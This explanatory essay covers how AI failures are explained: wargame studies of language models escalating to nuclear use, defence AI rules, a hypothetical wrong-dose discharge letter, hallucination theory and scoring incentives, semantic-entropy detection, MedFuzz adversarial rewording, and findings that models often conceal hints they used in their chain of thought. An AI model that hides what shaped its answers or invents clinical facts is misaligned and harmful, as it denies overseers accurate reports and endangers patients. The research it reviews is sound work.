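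In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the teams' decisions. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed in particular actions. They also varied with the model used and with whether it first simulated a discussion among the players. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. A planner who used such a model to predict how a cautious government would react might therefore get much the same answer as for a reckless one, and would be unable to tell from the text that this had happened.

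In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when there was a deadline, a change that testing only without deadlines would have missed.

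Twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often a model would escalate under any particular conditions. Payne also wrote the scenarios and the list of possible actions, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game to win. No armed force is known to let a language model decide whether to escalate. The studies are more relevant to planning, where an officer might ask a model for options and receive a list that favours force.

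### What the rules ask for

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most of its technical requirements concern testing. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and must retest it after significant changes. Operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status, but the directive does not require anyone to explain why the software produced a particular output.

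The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It applies to weapon systems, so a language model that summarises intelligence or suggests targets to a planner probably falls outside it, even if the planner accepts the suggestions in seconds.

The UK's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, including staff work. The principles it applies require both testing and explanation. Systems must be demonstrably reliable, the relevant people must "appropriately" understand the systems and their outputs, and the design must include the means of understanding them. How demanding this is depends on how "appropriately" is read. An operator who knows from test results when a model tends to fail might count as understanding it well enough, even if nobody could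 trace an individual output to its cause. Under a stricter reading, few language models would meet the requirement.

Neither document binds suppliers or prevents a department from changing its own policy. The US deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and the Department can rewrite the directive. A supplier that doubts its model is fit for autonomous weapons therefore has some reason to want the limit in its contract as well.

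## What an explanation of a failure mode must contain

An explanation of a failure mode covers a whole class of outputs, whereas the reasons a US bank gives a refused applicant explain a single decision. It should show why outputs of that kind go wrong, when they will go wrong again and what would prevent it. According to *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), explainable AI is usually used to find what would have changed the result in one case, while causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, is used to study a sample of cases. Explaining a failure mode is closer to causal inference because it also covers many cases.

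Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that describe a patient's treatment and current drugs to her own doctor. One patient's record mentions bisoprolol, a heart drug, but gives no dose. The draft states "bisoprolol 5 mg once daily", but she takes 1.25 mg. A hospital doctor signs the draft, and the patient's own doctor then prescribes four times the right dose.

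The case is hypothetical, but similar errors occur. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products that write clinical notes from conversations. A panel of AI models confirmed 618 errors in the 565 notes. The largest group, 111 errors, concerned allergies and medication lists, and one note recorded half the paracetamol dose the doctor had specified.

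### Five accounts of one wrong dose

The easiest explanation to get is the model's own. When asked about a wrong dose, it might apologise and write that it assumed a typical dose instead of checking the record. This may be true, but the model could have written the same apology from the complaint alone. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then gave them the correct matches and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy in the basic test (23%, where guessing would give 33%) and the highest average confidence (88%). Its explanation may well have been right, since it usually attributed the teenager's formal prose to an adult. But it produced that explanation after seeing the answers, and nothing carried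 over between sessions, so the explanation could not improve its next attempt. The study illustrates the problem, but with only three texts it cannot show how common the problem is.

Models may become better at explaining themselves. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that their self-reports can vary greatly with the wording of the question, but says training can correct some of the faults. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports evidence that models trained to predict their own behaviour can have some privileged access to it. The hospital could test for this by asking the model, before it drafts anything, to predict which records will lead it to invent a dose.

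A second account, that language models hallucinate, is true but doesn't identify a cause. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews several possible causes, including false associations that outweigh true ones and failures to apply knowledge the model has. These would probably need different remedies. This account also gives a doctor no reason to check the bisoprolol dose before anything else in the letter.

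Next, software could highlight the words in the record that most influenced the "5". Suppose it highlights "bisoprolol" and "heart failure". This suggests that the model guessed the dose from the drug and the illness, but the same words might be highlighted when the record contains the dose and the model copies it correctly. This record is unusual because the dose is missing, and software can only highlight words that are there.

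The hospital might instead test the model on 2,000 old records and count the invented doses:

| Records | Number | Summaries with an invented dose | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication list missing | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Medication list present | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |

Doctors could now catch 60 of the 78 errors by checking the doses in a tenth of the summaries. These figures are invented, but Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *RxScribe Bench*. They had four recent models transcribe 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics into a form. The models should have left a field blank when the prescription gave no information for it, but they filled in between 7% (GPT-5.6) and 21% (Claude Opus 5) of such fields. By contrast, *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found no clinical hallucinations in 135 letters to insurers when the researchers supplied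 all the clinical data. Both results are consistent with the idea that models invent information when data is missing, but the studies can't establish this because their tasks differed in many other ways.

The hospital's own count has the same weakness. Perhaps the list is usually missing when a patient arrives as an emergency, and hurried notes are the real problem. The format in which the software passes the record to the model may also matter. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) found that it affected how accurately some models listed a patient's drugs.

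The last account concerns the model's internal process. Researchers might find internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) that become active before the model invents a dose, and show that switching them off removes the invented dose. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) reports a partial effect of this kind in a small model, Gemma 2B, which summarised 1,006 articles. A second model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (fully hallucinated). Suppressing ten of 16,384 features lowered the average score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. The features seem to contribute to the hallucinations, but suppressing them left most of the problem in place.

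Researchers can make an error disappear without finding its cause. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to make a small language model recognise medical emergencies it had missed. Switching off concepts associated with the emergencies corrected 17 of 85 misses. Switching off randomly chosen concepts corrected 26, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the random comparison, the 17 corrections might have looked like proof that the researchers had found the cause.

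### Six criteria

The faults of these accounts suggest what a good one would need:

1. Faithfulness. The factors it names really produced the errors.
2. Stated conditions. A user can recognise the risky cases before knowing whether the output is wrong.
3. Rate and severity. It includes how often the error occurs under those conditions and how much harm it does.
4. Prediction. It correctly forecasts failures in new cases, not only in those that revealed the pattern.
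5. A working remedy. Someone has tried the proposed change, and the errors fell without too many new ones appearing.
6. Outside checking. Someone who neither built nor sells the model can repeat the test.

| Account | Faithful | Conditions | Rate and severity | Prediction | Remedy | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | Unknown | None | None | Untested | None | Hard |
| "Language models hallucinate" | True but vague | None | None | Too vague to test | None | Easy, but of little use |
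| Highlighted words | Doubtful | One case only | None | Untested | None | Possible with access to the model |
| Measured rate | Cause unproven | Yes | Rate only | Testable | Untried | Yes |
| Confirmed internal process | Yes, with proper controls | Only if tested on many records | None | Possible | Yes, if few new errors appear | Needs access to the model's internals |

None of the five explanations passes every test. The measured rate would be the most useful to the hospital, although it doesn't show how severe the errors are. An invented dose matters more for a heart drug than for a vitamin, and some kinds of error are worse than others. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, an evaluation at a Japanese hospital, reports that 10 of 19 hallucinations were major, meaning that they affected diagnosis or treatment. Five of the six fabrications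 were major, compared with five of the 12 errors of context. The numbers are small, but counting all 19 equally would hide this difference.

Researchers can easily infer a cause from a pattern of errors without testing it. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined summaries of reports on operations to remove blood clots. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for the blood vessel, and 31% misidentified the vessel that the surgeon had reopened. The paper suggests that the reports repeat such terms so often that the models combine them wrongly. This is plausible, but it remains a guess until someone changes the wording of the reports and checks whether the errors fall.

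Researchers also often propose remedies without trying them. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* reports that a model got the patient's age wrong in a third of 25 summaries, and suggests calculating the age beforehand and including it in the data, which would very likely work. Even an effective remedy may address few of the failures. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly mistook the ingredients of one heart drug. Looking up ingredients automatically could prevent this, but factual errors made up only 14% of the system's failures.

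Outside checking is hard because the result depends on the checker. When Fox and colleagues varied the standard for confirming an error, the share of sampled notes with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%. Automated checkers also make mistakes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the checker flagged 606 statements, 235 of them wrongly. Anyone who publishes a failure rate should therefore also publish the definition of an error and a sample of the judgements.

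### Testing a cause by changing it

The hospital can test whether the missing list causes the errors. It takes 200 records with a complete list, deletes the list from a copy of each, and has the model write a draft from each version. If 2 of the original records and 56 of the altered copies lead to invented doses, hurried notes cannot explain the difference, because only the list differs. If adding pharmacist-checked lists to the 200 incomplete records then reduces the errors there from 60 to 4, the hospital also has a remedy.

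This reasoning follows the interventionist account of causal explanation in the philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first by an intervention would change the second. An intervention must affect the result only through the supposed cause and must not be correlated with other causes of the result. Deleting the list from a copy meets these conditions, but comparing emergency patients with planned admissions doesn't, because the two groups differ in many ways besides the list. On Woodward's account, an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different, and it is better if it holds under a wider range of circumstances. A result that held on every ward, for every drug and for the next version of the model would explain more than one that held only in cardiology.

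The account helps settle a question about faithfulness because it allows the cause to be outside the model. The missing list and the model's internal process could both be causes of the wrong dose, with the list acting through the process. Mattioli and colleagues likewise note that one decision can have many explanations. The hospital can do something about the list, while the supplier is better placed to change the model's internals. An experiment on the records would give the hospital a faithful explanation it can act on, though that explanation might stop holding when the supplier updates the model.

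Woodward's account covers causes, conditions and remedies well. It has less to do with severity or outside checking, because a causal claim can be true even if the error is harmless and only the supplier can test the claim. An explanation must include severity and allow outside checking because its purpose is to help people decide whether to depend on the model.

Air-accident investigation has a similar purpose. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard, its sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. The final report must set out the facts, the analysis, the causes or contributing factors, and any safety recommendations. The investigating state must publish it, and a state that receives a recommendation has 90 days to reply with the action it will take or its reasons for taking none. The statement that language models hallucinate is useless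 as an explanation of a failure because it identifies no cause and gives no guidance on prevention.

Major accidents are rare, so accident investigators usually study one in great depth and may never establish how often that kind of failure occurs. A hospital can run the same record through its model a thousand times, so it can easily measure how often a failure occurs and run experiments. But accident investigators have a right to examine the wreckage and all relevant material, while a hospital has to rely on its contract for access to its supplier's training data or tests.

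### The robustness criteria

Many explanations of AI outputs do not come with an experiment like the hospital's, and there is usually no known right answer to compare them with. For these cases, *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) proposes two criteria for testing whether explanations are consistent.

Explanation method robustness concerns a single method. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases, where a case *z* is an input together with its output. If *X*(*z*) is the explanation of case *z*, and *d′* and *d* measure the distance between cases and between explanations, the two requirements are:

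- if *d′*(*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>) < ε, then *d*(*X*(*z*<sub>1</sub>), *X*(*z*<sub>2</sub>)) < δ
- if *d′*(*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>) > ε′, then *d*(*X*(*z*<sub>1</sub>), *X*(*z*<sub>2</sub>)) > δ′

Someone has to choose the thresholds ε, δ, ε′ and δ′ to suit the context.

Explanatory robustness requires two methods with the same goal to give the same explanation of the same case, once both are translated into a common form. They should not agree about cases that really differ. Schuster and Boge want each method to pass the first criterion before it is compared with others, because unreliable methods might agree by accident.

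Popular explanation methods have failed these tests. In one study, saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, looked very similar whether the network was trained or had random settings. In another, SHAP and LIME, two methods that banks use to explain credit decisions, rarely agreed.

In the discharge case, the apology would fail the first requirement if rephrasing the question produced a different reason. The statement that language models hallucinate never changes, so it meets the first requirement but fails the second. The hospital could test the highlight by changing the patient's name, which should not affect the marked words. It could then add the line "bisoprolol 1.25 mg" to the record. If the model copies this dose, the highlight should move to the new line. If the highlight stays on "heart failure", the hospital cannot use it to tell an invented dose from a copied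 one.

The second requirement can be too strict when the aim is to explain a failure mode. Two patients with different illnesses and different drugs may both get a wrong dose because their lists are missing. Their cases are far apart, but the explanation should be the same. Schuster and Boge offer a weaker version that lets distant cases share an explanation as long as this rarely happens. Even that could be too strict for a failure mode that affects many kinds of patient. The hospital could avoid this problem by measuring distance by whether the list is missing, but it would then have to suspect the cause before it could run the test.

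Explanatory robustness could also mislead the hospital. Two highlighting methods might agree on "bisoprolol" and "heart failure" and both miss the missing list, because neither can highlight text that isn't there. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and their paper presents no new experiments. Their criteria are best at exposing bad explanations, and the hospital's experiment with the lists would be stronger evidence that an explanation is good.

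### Who needs which part

The patient needs the least theory, but she does need to know that her letter contained a wrong dose, what the right dose is, whether the mistake could have harmed her, and whom to ask. A 30% error rate in other people's records won't help her decide what dose to take.

The doctor who signs the letter needs a warning sign and a quick way to check. A message such as "No medication list in this record: confirm every dose" would be enough. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that the location of errors may depend on their type, and argues that clinicians reviewing the text critically need to know where errors are likely. Yuan, Rui and colleagues (2025), in *LCDS*, describe a system that links statements in a discharge summary to their sources in the record. The invented dose would have no genuine source to link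 to, and the missing link would be a useful warning if the software showed it clearly.

To decide whether to keep the model and which remedy to pay for, the hospital needs the rates, the severity, the cost of having a pharmacist complete the lists, and the results of the experiment. It also has to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

A regulator needs evidence that holds beyond one hospital, and enough detail about the method for someone else to repeat it. It also needs to know whether users can spot the failures. According to Basu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The doctor's one-line warning might help meet this requirement, but the regulator would need the hospital's tests to know that the warning was true.

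A full account of the model would satisfy none of these people, because nobody could understand it. Any simpler account leaves something out, and choosing what to omit requires knowing the listener. Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer explaining a diagnostic system that combines the results of many decision trees. A doctor would follow quickly if the engineer began with how doctors seek second opinions, but the engineer may begin with the mathematics and run out of time. For the discharge summaries, it would be safest to derive all four versions of the explanation from the same set of tests. Otherwise the supplier could give the regulator and the doctors conflicting explanations without anyone noticing.

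### Whether people would pass

One objection is that these criteria are too strict for any complex system, including a human expert. Doctors can't report the workings of their own brains, and people's accounts of themselves are often wrong. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who found that healthy people gave plausible reasons for their choices that did not match how they had made them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, in which the language-dominant hemisphere invented reasons for actions that the other had started. A doctor's apology for a wrong dose might therefore be no more faithful to the cause of the error than the model's.

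This is a good argument against demanding that a model explain itself truthfully when people cannot. It is weaker against the six criteria, because they apply to an explanation of a pattern of errors, which need not come from the person or machine that made them. Suppose a hospital finds that junior doctors write twice as many wrong doses in the last two hours of a night shift. It shortens the shifts for a randomly chosen half of them, and that half makes fewer errors. If the hospital also records the harm and lets outsiders check its findings, the explanation could meet all six criteria without anyone examining the doctors' thinking.

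There are also reasons to ask more of a model than of a doctor. A hospital can give a model the same record a thousand times, with no memory of earlier attempts carried over, which it cannot do with a doctor. The same model may be drafting letters in hundreds of hospitals, so a single failure mode can harm many more patients than one doctor's bad habit. A doctor who is unsure of a dose may stop and ask, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* notes that the brain has dedicated circuits for detecting errors. Models show some self-correction too, but the products that Fox and colleagues tested often filled gaps with invented details. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

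The objection does show that not every explanation must pass all six tests before anyone uses a model. Some philosophers go further and argue that enough evidence of reliability makes explanation largely unnecessary. For a letter that a doctor checks line by line, it may be enough to know the conditions in which the failure occurs and its rate. If the hospital wants to send letters without a doctor's review, it should also have a remedy that has worked on new records and a check by someone outside the company that sells the model.

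## Explaining when and how often a model fails

When and how often a model fails is usually the easiest part of an explanation to obtain, because researchers can measure it without examining the model's internals. They give the model many inputs and record which outputs are wrong. A hospital can do this even if the supplier discloses nothing. The results are useful to the doctor who signs the letters if she can use them to judge whether an output is worth checking before she relies on it.

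### Why training leads to false statements

The best-known statistical account of hallucination is *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. They show that even if every statement in that text is true, a model that imitates it well will still write false ones.

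Their argument compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |*E*| possible errors, the model's verdict is "valid" when that probability is above 1/|*E*| and "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

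error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model generates the statements it classifies as valid and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, since a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

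If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model that has learned only that there are 365 possible dates gives each a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it and is classified as an error, including all the true items, which make up half the test. The formula gives 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, so the model must get at least 99.7% of its answers wrong. A model that picks a date at random will be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

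The share of facts that appear only once in a training text can be used to estimate how much the text leaves out. Suppose someone reads 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who come up only once. Roughly one in five of the next mentions will probably concern somebody new. Kalai and colleagues use this estimate, which Alan Turing devised, to conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections, including (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. That term lowers the 20% by almost 12 percentage points with a million examples and by about 1.5 points with 100 million.

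The theorem applies to models that have had only pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise wrote "I don't know". Such a model would no longer imitate the training text, however.

The account is a useful but rough guide to which outputs to check. It predicts few errors about capital cities, which appear often in the training text, and many about details found in only one obituary. A patient's current dose is an extreme case because it normally doesn't appear in the training text at all. If the patient's record omits it too, the model can only guess or leave the dose out.

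But users cannot look up how often a fact appeared in training, and some errors don't fit the pattern. Academics publicise their work, so references to it should appear many times, yet models are notorious for inventing references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They also attribute errors in counting letters to poor models. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", perhaps because it receives tokens rather than letters. A user who checked only obscure facts would miss such errors.

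### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining ones largely to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. If a model guesses on 40 questions with a 25% chance of being right on each, it will on average gain 10 points and make 30 false statements. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it might still score "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because the model still gains by guessing when the search fails.

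The 2025 paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer scores 1 point and "I don't know" scores zero. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which seems to be a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) An answer that is 60% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 1 and the same answer has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should give it. In general, an answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), which is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*.

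If a model followed this rule, a hospital could set a threshold of 0.95 for drug doses and 0.5 for background reading, and the doctor could see from the gaps in a letter what to look up.

### Whether models can follow the rule

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 short factual questions to four models released in 2025, with and without a stated scoring rule. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they conflict. The table shows the average score per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

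| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and the check helped further. But under ordinary grading the check lowered accuracy (Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out.

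The results were much worse with higher penalties. The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than answering "I don't know" every time. A user who told one of these models to answer only if it was 75% sure could not rely on it to comply, at least on questions this hard.

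Developers might train models to follow the rule. One earlier attempt failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a training method that compares several answers to the same question and divides their scores by the spread of those scores. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones count as +1 and the wrong ones as −1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty therefore has almost no effect on what the model learns.

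He and colleagues removed the division, reduced the largest penalties and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B. When they raised the accuracy they asked for from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is progress, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy would still have got nearly twice as many wrong answers as they were willing to accept.

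### Objections to the account

The main published objection is that models may be unable to tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model which is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

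Published scores on realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with a score of 0.71, Yona and colleagues found that reducing errors from 25% to 5% required withholding 52% of the right answers. If those error rates are shares of all questions, a model asked 1,000 questions would withhold 390 right answers to avoid 200 wrong ones. With a score of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of the right answers.

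Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the stakes. A doctor might be willing to look up two doses unnecessarily for each wrong one she avoids, while someone using a chatbot for trivia would probably switch to another. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give its uncertain answers with a hedge that reflects how likely it is to give the same answer again. This would preserve the right answers, but it would not flag errors the model makes with confidence.

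Cost is another objection. According to an essay in The Conversation, estimating certainty takes much more computation than guessing, and the business incentives in consumer AI favour fast, overconfident answers. The consistency check above, for example, calls the model three times instead of once. A hospital might still pay for the extra calls when the output is a drug dose.

*Innovation* (2026) notes that a 2024 forerunner of this work defined a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote a truth that Wikipedia lacked. The newer version largely avoids this problem by letting the researcher define which statements are errors.

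The paper's emphasis on benchmarks is somewhat convenient for developers, and three of the four people who wrote it work or have worked for OpenAI. A developer can still accept a lower score and train its model to abstain, even if benchmarks reward guessing.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

A user can estimate a model's uncertainty without asking the model to report it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, they got three different dates, all wrong. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues published a method called semantic entropy, which is based on such disagreement. The software asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", which count as one answer. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share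 of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose the hospital's model drafts a discharge letter ten times for the patient whose record gives no dose of bisoprolol. Five drafts give 5 mg, three give 2.5 mg and two give 10 mg. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten drafts agreed and about 2.3 if they all differed. The hospital could flag any dose with an entropy above, say, 0.5, so that the doctor knows to check it before signing. For longer texts, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a version that takes one claim at a time and tests whether each of 25 other responses supports it, contradicts it or does neither.

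But if 5 mg is the dose that appeared most often in the model's training data, all ten drafts may give 5 mg. The entropy is then 0, and the check misses the error. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues aimed only to detect arbitrary errors, which they called confabulations. High entropy also doesn't reveal the cause. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that it cannot distinguish a gap in the model's knowledge from, for example, poor calibration. The doctor would learn that the dose is doubtful, but not that the missing medication list is the reason.

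Newer detectors combine semantic entropy with other signals. *BEACON* (2026) uses 31 signals, including whether the answer stays the same when someone rewords the question. On its own benchmark, it reached an AUROC of 0.825 in its best run, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. Farquhar and colleagues had reported an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, so a detector's published score is a poor guide to how well it would work on a particular hospital's letters.

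Many of these signals would probably also miss an error that the model repeats however the question is worded. To catch such an error, the software needs a source outside the model, such as the family doctor's list of the patient's drugs. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes detectors that look up such sources. Repeated sampling is also expensive, since ten drafts cost about ten times as much as one. Researchers have developed cheaper substitutes that read the model's internal state, but hospitals seldom have access to that state.

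### Searching for groups of failures

In the hospital example, somebody had to suspect that the missing medication list mattered before anyone could measure its effect. Software can search for such patterns automatically by labelling each old record with details such as ward, drug, length and missing fields, calculating the error rate for every combination of labels, and reporting the combinations with the highest rates. Other programs write new test cases. ProbeLLM, for example, varies questions that a model has already got wrong.

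In *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025) describe MedFuzz, a medical program of this kind from 2024. One language model plays the attacker and rewrites medical test questions so that they violate the assumptions behind them. The MedFuzz researchers then check whether the model under test still answers correctly. They found that even subtle changes of wording can disrupt its reasoning. A simpler method is to change one detail, such as the patient's sex, and check whether the advice changes. Wang and colleagues note that most tests for bias use small sets of handmade cases or reviews of past outputs.

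MedFuzz can find weaknesses that a fixed test would miss. However, its attacker rewords questions to cause failures, so the attacker's success rate is not the error rate a hospital should expect. To estimate that rate, the hospital would first have to measure how often the troublesome wordings occur in its own records.

Any search through many groups will also find some that look bad only by chance. Suppose a model gets 5% of letters wrong whatever the record contains, and the software examines 1,000 groups of 20 letters. About 16 of those groups will contain four or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 20%. The hospital can identify these chance results by testing the model on new records from the worst groups, where their error rates should fall to around 5%.

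A group of records that passes this test gives the doctor a warning before the model writes anything, and the warning covers errors that the model makes every time. However, the doctor has to be able to recognise the group. Records without a medication list are easy to recognise, but software may also find groups whose records resemble one another only statistically. The software would then have to display the warning itself.

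### What an update does to the pattern

Two small OpenAI models show how much error patterns can differ between one supplier's products. Kalai and colleagues gave both the same 4,326 questions as before.

| Result | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% | 21.8% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% | 76.7% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% | 1.5% |

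GPT-5-mini, the later model, was slightly less accurate than o4-mini but gave far fewer wrong answers, mainly because it abstained so often. Of the answers it gave, 57% were wrong, compared with 79% for o4-mini. An instruction to guess undid nearly all of this improvement (last column). A bank or hospital could therefore change its model's error profile by editing its own instructions, without an update from the supplier.

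An update can make an old explanation harmful even if the new model is better. In the hospital's count of 2,000 letters, doctors who checked only the 200 written without a medication list caught 60 invented doses and missed 18. Suppose a new version makes 60 errors instead of 78, with 10 in those 200 letters and 50 in the rest. If the doctors still check only the 200, they will miss 50 errors, almost three times as many as before.

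Semantic entropy would be more reliable after an update, since the software calculates it afresh for each letter, although the hospital might need a new cut-off. When the hospital repeats its count after an update, a small sample may not reveal a change in the error rate. Among 200 letters from complete records, it would expect 2 errors from the old version and 5 or 6 from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among all 1,800, it would expect 18 and 50, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

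## Explaining failures from a model's reasoning and internal mechanisms

An error count goes out of date when the supplier changes the model, partly because it does not show what causes the errors. Two other kinds of evidence might show the causes. The first is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that many models write before they answer. Anyone who has the text can read it, but some suppliers hide it for commercial reasons. The second is the model's internal activity, which researchers study in a field called mechanistic interpretability. This work requires specialists with access to the model.

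### Whether models mention the hints they use

If a model recommends an alternative to penicillin and its chain of thought mentions the patient's allergy, a doctor will naturally assume that the allergy was a reason for the choice. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of assumption. They added a suggested answer to a question, such as "the answer is C", and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the suggestion. Barez and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the models usually gave the suggested answer, although they would often have given a different one without it. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the other cases, the models argued for the answer without saying that it had been suggested.

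If adding a hint to the prompt consistently changes a model's answer, the hint had an effect, whatever the chain of thought contains. Deleting the medication list from a copy of a patient's record tests the list's effect in the same way.

The rates depend on the test. Barez and colleagues also cite an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialised reasoning model, did so only 7% of the time. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports that models systematically underreported hints in a larger study of more than 9,000 test cases.

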